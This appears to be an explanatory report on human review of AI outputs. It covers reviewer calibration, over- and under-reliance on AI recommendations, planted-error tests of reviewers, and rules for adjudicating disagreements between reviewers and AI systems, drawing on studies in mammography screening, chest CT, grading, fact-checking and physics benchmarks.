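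Researchers often measure calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and average accuracy. This measure is crude because overconfidence on hard cases can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones. A finer method groups judgements by stated confidence and checks the accuracy of each group, but it would still give a perfect score to a reviewer who states the same confidence for every judgement, as long as it matches their average accuracy. An organization that rewards its reviewers only for good calibration may therefore end up with reviewers whose confidence doesn't show which of their judgements are more likely to be wrong.

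### Confidence in oneself, in the system and in one answer

A validator who disagrees with a system needs to estimate how often they are right on such cases, how often the system is right in general, and how likely the system is to be right this time. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the validator is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or a 69% chance, so the validator should accept the system's answer.

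A validator who wrongly believes that they are right 95% of the time will put the system's chance of being right in a disagreement at 32% and overrule it, even though they have estimated its accuracy correctly. But if the system is right only 70% of the time on scans like this one, its actual chance of being right in a disagreement drops to 37%, and the validator should overrule it.

Designers have mostly tried to help people judge the system more accurately. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) objects that most methods tell users to doubt the AI when its confidence is low but ignore the users' own chance of being right. That advice doesn't help someone who would only be guessing. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in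 their own judgement. If that is generally true, publishing a system's accuracy will not persuade people to defer to it enough. The participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, so the same people could overrate their own judgement and still check too little.

Mistaken beliefs about the system's accuracy also affect how much workers rely on it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the system succeeds 65% of the time. Workers who believe it succeeds 70% of the time may rely on it too much, while those who believe 60% do more of the work by hand and lose some of the system's benefit.

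Experience with one AI model may be a poor guide to another, because current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed instead of declining to answer on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

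These percentages measure how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not how often its answers are wrong overall. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. If one guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining 30, about 20% of the answers it gives will be wrong. If the other guesses wrongly on 4%, fewer than 2% will be. A validator who learned to trust the cautious model and then switched to the other would have to become much more suspicious, even though both models know the same amount.

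### When a system gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice a failing system. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from what looked like an AI system, and told them it had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set the recommendations themselves, so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five, then none. For the last ten sounds, they also paired each one with the visual trace of a different recording as a further sign of malfunction.

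The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and each question had two possible answers, so 58% was also the share of errors they caught. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%, so they were giving the failing system too much weight. They had given it too little in the first block, when it was more accurate than they were. They overrode between about 10% and 21% of its right answers in that block, depending on how many of them caught its one error.

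Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Yet the rise in disagreements with the system would have been a strong clue. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the system's, would disagree with it on about a quarter of the sounds in the first block and four-fifths in the last.

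Participants' ratings suggest that many who noticed more disagreements blamed themselves rather than the system. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these unaided answers held steady over the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them fell. Their trust in the system also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

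Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, but experience made no difference to the results. Real systems seldom go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, though a slower decline might be even harder to notice. Participants accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations in the last block, which is not unusual. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of wrong advice.

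### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing techniques make people think a case through instead of accepting a suggestion. One such technique is making people commit to an answer before they see the system's. In the heart-sound trial, it brought no overall benefit. In the last block, the group that decided first scored 52%, and the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With only 24 people in each group, that difference in a single block could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that deciding first does harm.

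*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI at work, reports earlier evidence that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations, although users liked it less. But accepting fewer wrong recommendations doesn't always improve accuracy, because people who have committed to an answer may also reject more correct ones, as they did in *Beyond AI advice*.

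That tradeoff cannot explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, where every recommendation was wrong and participants would have scored higher by keeping their own answers. Perhaps deciding first helps only people who trust their first answer. Writing that answer down makes each disagreement with the system obvious, and people who believe the system is 96% accurate may see each one as another mistake of their own.

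Deciding first also leaves a record of what validators would have answered alone, which an organization needs to measure the expertise gap. This record is useful even if deciding first changes no one's mind. Schlicker and colleagues add that deciding first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

### How the label "AI" changes corrections

Experts may correct the same mistake differently if they think a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a checklist showing which of its five parts were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. This was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and told the others that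 an AI had.

When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from it if they thought a colleague had given the mark of 5, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the fair mark was 2, the average gap was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could be chance. The teachers therefore corrected an unfairly low mark less when they thought it came from an AI, but they did not defer more to an AI's unfairly high mark than to a colleague's.

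Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent. Their evidence is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI less able than the colleague whether the mark was too low or too high. The effect seemed stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences are uncertain. The staff who are most at ease with AI may therefore not be an organization's strictest checkers.

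### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

Giving reviewers more time is a natural remedy for hasty approval. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, an older AI model that was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. After doing their research without AI, they gave a final estimate.

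Each person spent roughly 16 hours on research and ended up about 74% accurate, no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so they had become somewhat better at telling right from wrong, but not enough to offset the general rise in confidence.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer," one wrote about a question on evidence law that GPT-4 had got wrong. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the more likely it was to uncover an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a lawyer would find a contradiction in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. If the lawyer finds none, the chance that the answer is right rises to 94%.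 If a novice who would find a contradiction in only 20% of such cases finds none, it rises to just 79%, so a novice who feels as sure as the lawyer is much too confident.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

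Showing reviewers arguments for both answers may help a little more. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, which Recchia and colleagues describe in an extended version of the paper, these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Overall, though, people who saw them scored 73%, compared with 75% for the model alone.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Reviewers may do better if they see what the system found but not its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual workers were right on 75.1%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the usable runs as its confidence.

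The fact-checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated and identified the sentences where people could help. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to the workers and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The routers that Shi and colleagues tested did not produce such a gain, partly because their model could give consistent but wrong answers. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it did best on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result somewhat, but various other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

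The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output on the doubtful sentences. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict were correct about 86% of the time when the AI was correct, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than those without help. Workers who saw the verdict and the AI's confidence, but not its reasoning, also relied on the AI too much.

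Workers who saw only search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than unaided workers when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%). When the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Quotations can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and workers who see no verdict have to reach their own. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when workers had this help on the doubtful sentences. Showing workers a case for each of the two opposing verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy.

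The evidence no longer helped the workers in a later round, when they had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences. A display that suits new validators may therefore need to change as they improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) predicts a similar effect as the system improves. In this model, a good confidence signal is valuable because it lets users avoid the tasks on which the AI is weak, and it becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable.

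General warnings help a validator less in judging a particular answer. In the experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants said they had detected errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4% and 20.5%, did not differ significantly. Most people already believe that AI makes mistakes. In a US survey from May 2025, 70% of respondents thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they did so at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

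### Who gains from knowing their own limits

People who are bad at a task and know it have the most to gain from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by asking people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. The experiment had 732 participants, according to INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*. AI improved performance more for people with low ability and, among people of equal ability, for those with accurate beliefs about their own performance.

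Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time and have an AI that is right 80% of the time. The one who knows their own accuracy will usually defer to the AI and score close to 80%, while the one who believes they are right 90% of the time will keep overruling it and gain little. The journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, estimates that AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly.

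In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier. When he scored each diagnosis as right or wrong, the radiologists' average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more from AI, roughly equal to the whole group's average gain.

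This is only a correlation, and it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used the finer measure that groups judgements by stated confidence. He also helped write the study he was testing. Still, the result is some evidence that self-knowledge matters for professionals as well as for people guessing ages from photographs.

Reviewers who can tell when they know the answer can improve results even if they cannot evaluate the AI's answers at all. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people who could chat with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, so their success probably did not come from cross-examining the model. Many may have given their own answer when they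 knew it and deferred to the model when they did not. This is sensible, but it cannot improve on the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

Using AI may also make people judge their own performance less accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes research in which people scored about three points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about four. Skills can change too. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study cannot prove that AI caused the decline, but a doctor who had not updated their self-assessment after such a decline would be overconfident.

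### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organization can measure its validators' catch rate by planting known errors in the material they review, as Bara suggests. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes this as a basic test for any executive who claims human review as a safeguard. If validators also state how sure they are of each answer, the organization can measure their calibration and discrimination.

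Measuring the wrongful override rate, or false-alarm rate, requires answers that someone has independently confirmed to be right, because ordinary output contains errors. If a system is 95% accurate, 1,000 unaltered answers contain about 50 errors. A validator who rejects 45 of the answers may have caught 45 errors or rejected 45 correct answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

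Small tests give very rough estimates. For a catch rate h measured on n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(h(1 − h) / n).

| Planted errors | Margin of error if the catch rate is 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

About 100 planted errors are enough to distinguish a validator who catches half from one who catches three-quarters. Even a perfect score on a short test proves little, since a validator who catches all 20 planted errors could still miss as many as 14% of errors in the long run.

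The wrongful override rate takes more work to measure because small differences in it matter. In the earlier break-even example, where the system was 95% accurate, review lowered accuracy if the validator overrode more than 2.1% of right answers. A validator who rejects 4 of 200 confirmed right answers has a measured rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 5%. Measuring a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 confirmed right answers.

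Pooling a team's results makes it easier to collect enough cases, but the average can hide large differences between reviewers. Among the hospital radiologists, for example, some rejected almost none of the AI's alerts and others rejected as many as half.

Planting many errors quickly also changes what the test measures, because people find more errors when errors are common. Suppose a validator reviews 50 answers a day from a system that is 95% accurate. Planting 100 errors at one a day takes about five months and raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 7%. Planting 20 a day takes only a week but raises the share to nearly a third. Validators who know a test is under way may also be more careful than usual.

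Planted errors may be unrealistic. Goulas and colleagues compared their marking errors with mistakes that ChatGPT made on the same kind of exercise, but their checklist made each error far easier to find than it would be in a real classroom. Real AI errors often occur in cases that also mislead people. Someone who plants errors at random will put most of them in easy cases, so the measured catch rate will be too high.

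An organization also cannot deliberately plant an error that nobody there can recognize. It can instead save real mistakes that were discovered later, such as a scan that the system called clear before the patient turned out to have cancer, and mix them into the ordinary workload. A law firm can test whether reviewers notice omissions by removing a controlling case from a memo that specialists have confirmed is complete. Such tests come closer to the errors that matter most, although a collection of past mistakes still leaves out those that nobody has discovered. The organization must also track every planted error and remove it before anyone acts on it, particularly if the validator has approved it.

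## Settling disagreements between reviewer and system

When a validator rejects a system's answer, the organization needs a procedure for deciding the final answer, called adjudication. The simplest rule is to accept the validator's judgment, and the opposite rule is to keep the system's answer. An organization can also ask a third reader or a panel to decide, or gather more evidence, for example by ordering another scan. The choice of procedure can matter more than the quality of the system. In the document review described earlier, giving junior lawyers the final say would have removed about a third of the relevant documents the AI had found.

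### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose that a reader and a system answer the same yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the expertise gap depends only on the disagreements:

gap = D × (2w − 1),

where D is the share of cases on which they disagree and w is the share of those disagreements in which the system is right. If the system is more accurate overall, w must be above one half, but the gap alone doesn't show how far above. A system that is 1.5 points more accurate than a reader is right in 55% of their disagreements if they disagree on 16% of cases, and in 88% if they disagree on only 2%.

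The overall figure can also hide a kind of disagreement in which the side that is less accurate overall is usually right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 17 radiologists in Singapore on mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

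| Readers | Disagreements | AI right | AI right when only the AI suspected cancer | AI right when only the reader suspected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 54.5% | 157 of 236 (67%) | 17 of 83 (20%) |
| Senior residents | 380 | 62.6% | 215 of 297 (72%) | 23 of 83 (28%) |
| Junior residents | 838 | 66.8% | 502 of 683 (74%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

For these 500 women, the best simple rule was to accept any suspicion of cancer, whether it came from the reviewer or the AI. This rule would have settled 70% of the disagreements between consultants and the AI correctly, compared with 55% for always following the AI. Although the AI was more accurate overall than each of the three groups, even junior residents were usually right when they alone suspected cancer.

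The same rule would fail in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Suppose that one woman in 100 has cancer and that the AI and the consultants make errors at the same rates as in Singapore. Among 10,000 women, the AI would flag about 16 with cancer and 780 without it whom the consultant would not flag. The consultant would flag about 7 with cancer and 170 without it whom the AI would not flag. Whichever of the two saw no cancer would be right in almost every disagreement, and the consultant would be right in 81% of all disagreements. In practice the error rates would shift too, because readers behave differently when cancer is common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of the mammograms in a set with many cancers, while the original radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms during routine screening.

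A screening programme has good reason to ask someone else to look at cases where the consultant and the AI disagree, even though the consultant is right most often. If the programme always followed the consultant, it would miss the 16 cancers that only the AI found. It could catch them by following the AI whenever it suspected cancer, but about 50 healthy women would then return for tests for each of those cancers.

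### Arbitration in British breast screening

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and an arbitration panel settles their disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when a Google AI system replaces the second reader. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and kept 45,602 after excluding the rest, mostly because the AI could not process their images. In the human arm they used the two original readers' recorded decisions, and in the AI arm they replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's.

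Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They reviewed only disagreements under one centre's rules and every proposed recall (calling a woman back for tests) under the other's. The records covered 39 months after each mammogram, so Warren and colleagues could count interval cancers, which surfaced between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening three years later.

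| Measure | Human arm before arbitration | Human arm after | AI arm before arbitration | AI arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity to cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity to interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity to cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

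The "before" columns count a recall by either reader as a recall. After arbitration, the AI arm did about as well as the human arm, with an overall sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0%. Both figures are low only because they include cancers that surfaced up to three years later. Arbitration removed most of the AI arm's lead in flagging those later cancers. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 women who had them, and the human arm about 51. Afterwards, the numbers were about 31 and 21.

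Replacing the second reader with AI halved screening reads but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads.

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Of the women affected, 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls, so 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each correct recall they dismissed. By the comparison of harms used earlier, these decisions did net harm only if dismissing a correct recall is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

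The arbitrators often had good reason to dismiss even the correct recalls. The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, and the researchers could compare these with the actual site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, no box marked the cancer, and for another 20, the AI marked the cancer but also drew boxes elsewhere. Tests aimed at the wrong part of the breast might have found nothing and falsely reassured the woman.

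Chance also explains some of the AI's early detections. The AI drew at least one box on the mammograms of 7% of the women who stayed healthy. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women who later developed cancer even if their mammograms showed no sign of disease. It flagged about 105. Many of these cancers may have been invisible to any human reader. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* cites an estimate that only 22% of cancers that appear later can be found on the earlier images, even in hindsight. A panel that looks for visible signs of cancer will tend to dismiss the AI's flags for the rest, however good the system is.

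But a cancer that people can't see may still leave traces in the image, as Karin Dembrower, who led a Swedish screening trial, points out in Capio S:t Göran's *10 ganger fler cancerfall hittas nar ai har flaggat en mammografiundersokning*. In 24 of the 84 British cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still dismissed it. The software did not display its scores, so they had little help telling strong flags from weak ones. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used such a system before.

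For some women, the arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse. They had these for 75% of the women whose correct recalls they overruled, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. They may have dismissed the AI's flags when they saw no change over time. A lack of change is reasonable evidence against cancer, but it can mislead if the earlier image already contained the tumour.

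These results suggest that studies that simulate arbitration may overstate the benefit of AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI at five screening services, found that cancer detection rose by 17.7% when it simulated replacing the second reader. With real arbitrators, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies covered different groups of women, but a simulation also has to assume how people will respond to the AI's flags, and in practice they dismissed most of the early flags.

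Arbitrators do much better with cancers that another person spotted. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that arbitrators in Danish screening had a sensitivity of 91.2% on the cases that reached them, close to the 92.6% in the British human arm. They saw only mammograms that had already worried someone, without the easy normal cases, so their specificity of only 52.5% does not mean that they were poor readers.

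### A third reader or a second look

A screening programme can add AI to its two human readers instead of replacing one of them. Dembrower led the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which measured how AI affected cancer detection and false alarms (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's verdict. If the AI flagged a mammogram that both had passed, the case still went to a consensus discussion, so the AI could add cases to the discussion but not remove any. According to the review *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, reading with AI found 4% more cancers than double reading by radiologists.

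The consensus panel appears to have been more sceptical of the AI's flags than of a radiologist's. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that cancer was more common among recalled women whose mammograms the AI had flagged than among those flagged by a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* takes this to mean that panels may recall too few of the women flagged by AI.

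This inference is plausible but not certain. If a panel demands stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag, a larger share of the women it recalls on AI flags will have cancer. But the same pattern would appear if the panel applied one standard to everyone and the AI flagged more of the obvious cancers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare borderline cases, or show panels the same mammogram with the flag credited sometimes to the AI and sometimes to a colleague.

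*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) is a German study of 15,356 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result, which was then available at the consensus meeting. Double reading found 105 cancers and the AI added 10, an increase of 9.5%. The number of cases discussed at the meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women recalled rose from 689 to 838. That is about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer.

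The AI and the radiologists found different kinds of tumour. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing type, so some might never have harmed the women. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including 4 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Letting the AI's negative results override the radiologists would have saved work but missed some of the cancers that most need early treatment.

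A design that takes less work asks the radiologist who judged a mammogram normal to look again. In PRAIM, a study of German screening described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software did this with a prompt called a safety net. In the AI group of 260,739 examinations, radiologists saw 2,233 prompts and accepted 1,077. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 prompts. That compares well with 86 extra discussions per cancer, although the comparison favors the prompts because the second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway. Judging the radiologists' decisions to reject the other 1,156 prompts would require knowing how many of those women later proved to have cancer.

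In PRAIM, radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal to consensus. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, so about 1% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 38% of those recalled after an accepted prompt. A programme that followed the AI in these cases would spare about 94 healthy women a recall for each cancer it missed. The German third-reader results are a reason to ask which cancers would be missed before adopting such a rule.

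Gathering more evidence can settle a disagreement without requiring anyone to spot what the system detected. *Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026* describes a trial that used an AI score to select 6.9% of women with negative mammograms for an MRI scan. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, nearly four times the rate in an earlier trial that selected women by breast density. If a panel had instead reviewed the flagged women's mammograms, it might have dismissed many of the flags, as the British arbitrators did. Gathering more evidence is the best rule when a better test exists and there are few enough flagged cases to use it on.

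Warren and colleagues suggest another way to bypass the panel, which is to recall women directly when the AI's confidence is very high. The PRAIM prompts give a rough estimate of how many of the women recalled would have cancer. At least 204 of the 2,233 women (9%) whose examinations triggered a displayed prompt had cancer. That is lower than the 15% among women recalled after ordinary double reading in the third-reader study, but not low enough to rule the idea out.

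### An adjudicator from the same profession

A third reader is useful only if they can side with either the reviewer or the system. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026), a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared a commercial AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The two differed on 546 scans, for example in the number of nodules or in the size, type or location of one. Digumarthy, a thoracic radiologist with 21 years of experience, reviewed these scans with both the AI's output and the original report in view, and agreed with the report in all but two. The researchers conclude that the tool performed poorly and that radiologists must verify its output.

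The tool may well have been poor. Some of its mistakes were obvious, and a colleague is a good judge of whether a nodule is in the upper or middle lobe of the lung. The specialists who wrote the reports had also seen the AI's output and could have adopted it if it was right. But the study cannot show how often the AI was right, because it did not use biopsies or later scans as the reference standard.

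A result of 544 to 2 is hard to explain if the adjudicator's mistakes were independent of the report's. Even if the AI had been wrong every time, an adjudicator who erred independently in 5% of cases would have sided with it about 27 times. Either the adjudicator made almost no mistakes, or the mistakes favoured the report. That could happen without any ill will, because radiologists with the same training tend to measure nodules the same way and overlook the same faint ones. The adjudicator also knew which answer came from a colleague.

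The criteria may also have favoured the report. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues define a serious discrepancy as one involving a nodule that could change the patient's care, generally a solid one of at least 6 mm, but their examples include nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm that the AI missed.

A hospital can get more independent verdicts from a radiologist by hiding which answer is the AI's, or by checking a sample of the verdicts against follow-up scans. An outsider would not necessarily judge better, because someone who is not a radiologist could not read the scan.

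### When the answer key is wrong

Disagreement can also reveal a mistake in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which experts in the field supplied along with solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. The researchers first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

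Errors in an answer key distort every measure of human review that relies on it. A reviewer who rejects a correct answer that the key marks wrong gets credit for catching an error, and one who approves it appears to have missed one. As the system improves, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its apparent errors. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that is right 60% of the time still makes most of its apparent errors itself, but for a system that is right 99% of the time, most of the apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

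Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. The physicists first checked whether the question was clear and the official solution correct. If not, they attributed the case to the test. Otherwise, they checked the model's answer and attributed the case to the grader if the answer was right, or to the model if it was wrong. On three of the tests, they attributed 4 of 152 cases to the model. In one grading error, the automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6·P/18, which is the same quantity.

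The audit removed 86 of 202 physics questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and the physics score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that rise could come from how the researchers chose questions to audit. They examined only those that this model had failed on every attempt, so a flawed question would have stayed in the test if the model's answer had matched an incorrect answer key. But the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose by nearly as much, from 47.0% to 75.7%, although its failures had played no part in the selection.

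A standing procedure can let an AI system challenge the answer key used to score it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested one such procedure, "audit-then-score", on claims from AI-written research reports. An expert first labels each claim as supported or not and gives a reason. When an AI agent disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence. An auditor compares the agent's case with the expert's and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger. The agent is then scored against the revised labels.

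Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by hiding 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Specialists working alone in their own fields labelled 60.8% of these correctly. The same specialists then audited challenges from an agent. The counts below correspond to the published percentages for the first round.

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
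| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the correct challenges and rejected 83% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, higher than that of their original labels or the agent's (72.7%), so adjudicating disagreements worked better than always siding with either one. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the labels were 90.9% accurate.

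These specialists accepted most of the valid challenges to their own earlier work, so people can judge such disputes fairly. It probably helped that each challenge came with evidence they could check, whereas the British arbitrators saw only a box on an image. However, the researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, an unusually high share, so someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Some of the early improvement may mean only that the specialists had become more suspicious, though the final 90.9% is too high for suspicion alone to explain.

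A stricter rule did not clearly help. When Huang and colleagues required both the human and an AI auditor to approve each change, accuracy rose from 86% to 88% after the second audit round but fell slightly, from 90.9% to 90.2%, after the third. The extra approval blocked some good corrections along with bad ones. The three audit rounds together took only about a third of the experts' total time, because fewer claims needed attention each round.

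The information shown to an adjudicator can bias the decision. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a similar audit of a medical test with 1,047 questions. Physicians saw the patient's details, the original label and the AI's written critique of it, and decided whether the problem described in the critique was real. They therefore read an argument against the label but none for it. Presenting the reasons for both answers, as audit-then-score does, makes it less likely that the adjudicator will choose an answer merely because it is the only one with an argument.

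### Working rules for adjudication

An organization should choose its rule separately for each kind of disagreement it can recognize at the time, such as when the AI flags a possible cancer and the consultant does not. To choose, it needs to know how often each side turns out to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one side is nearly always right and the other's rare correct answers matter little, the first side's answer can stand without a panel. If a better test is affordable, it will usually settle the disagreement more reliably than another opinion on the same evidence. Panels are best kept for disagreements where neither side's answer can stand by default, no better test is affordable, and a person can see what is in dispute.

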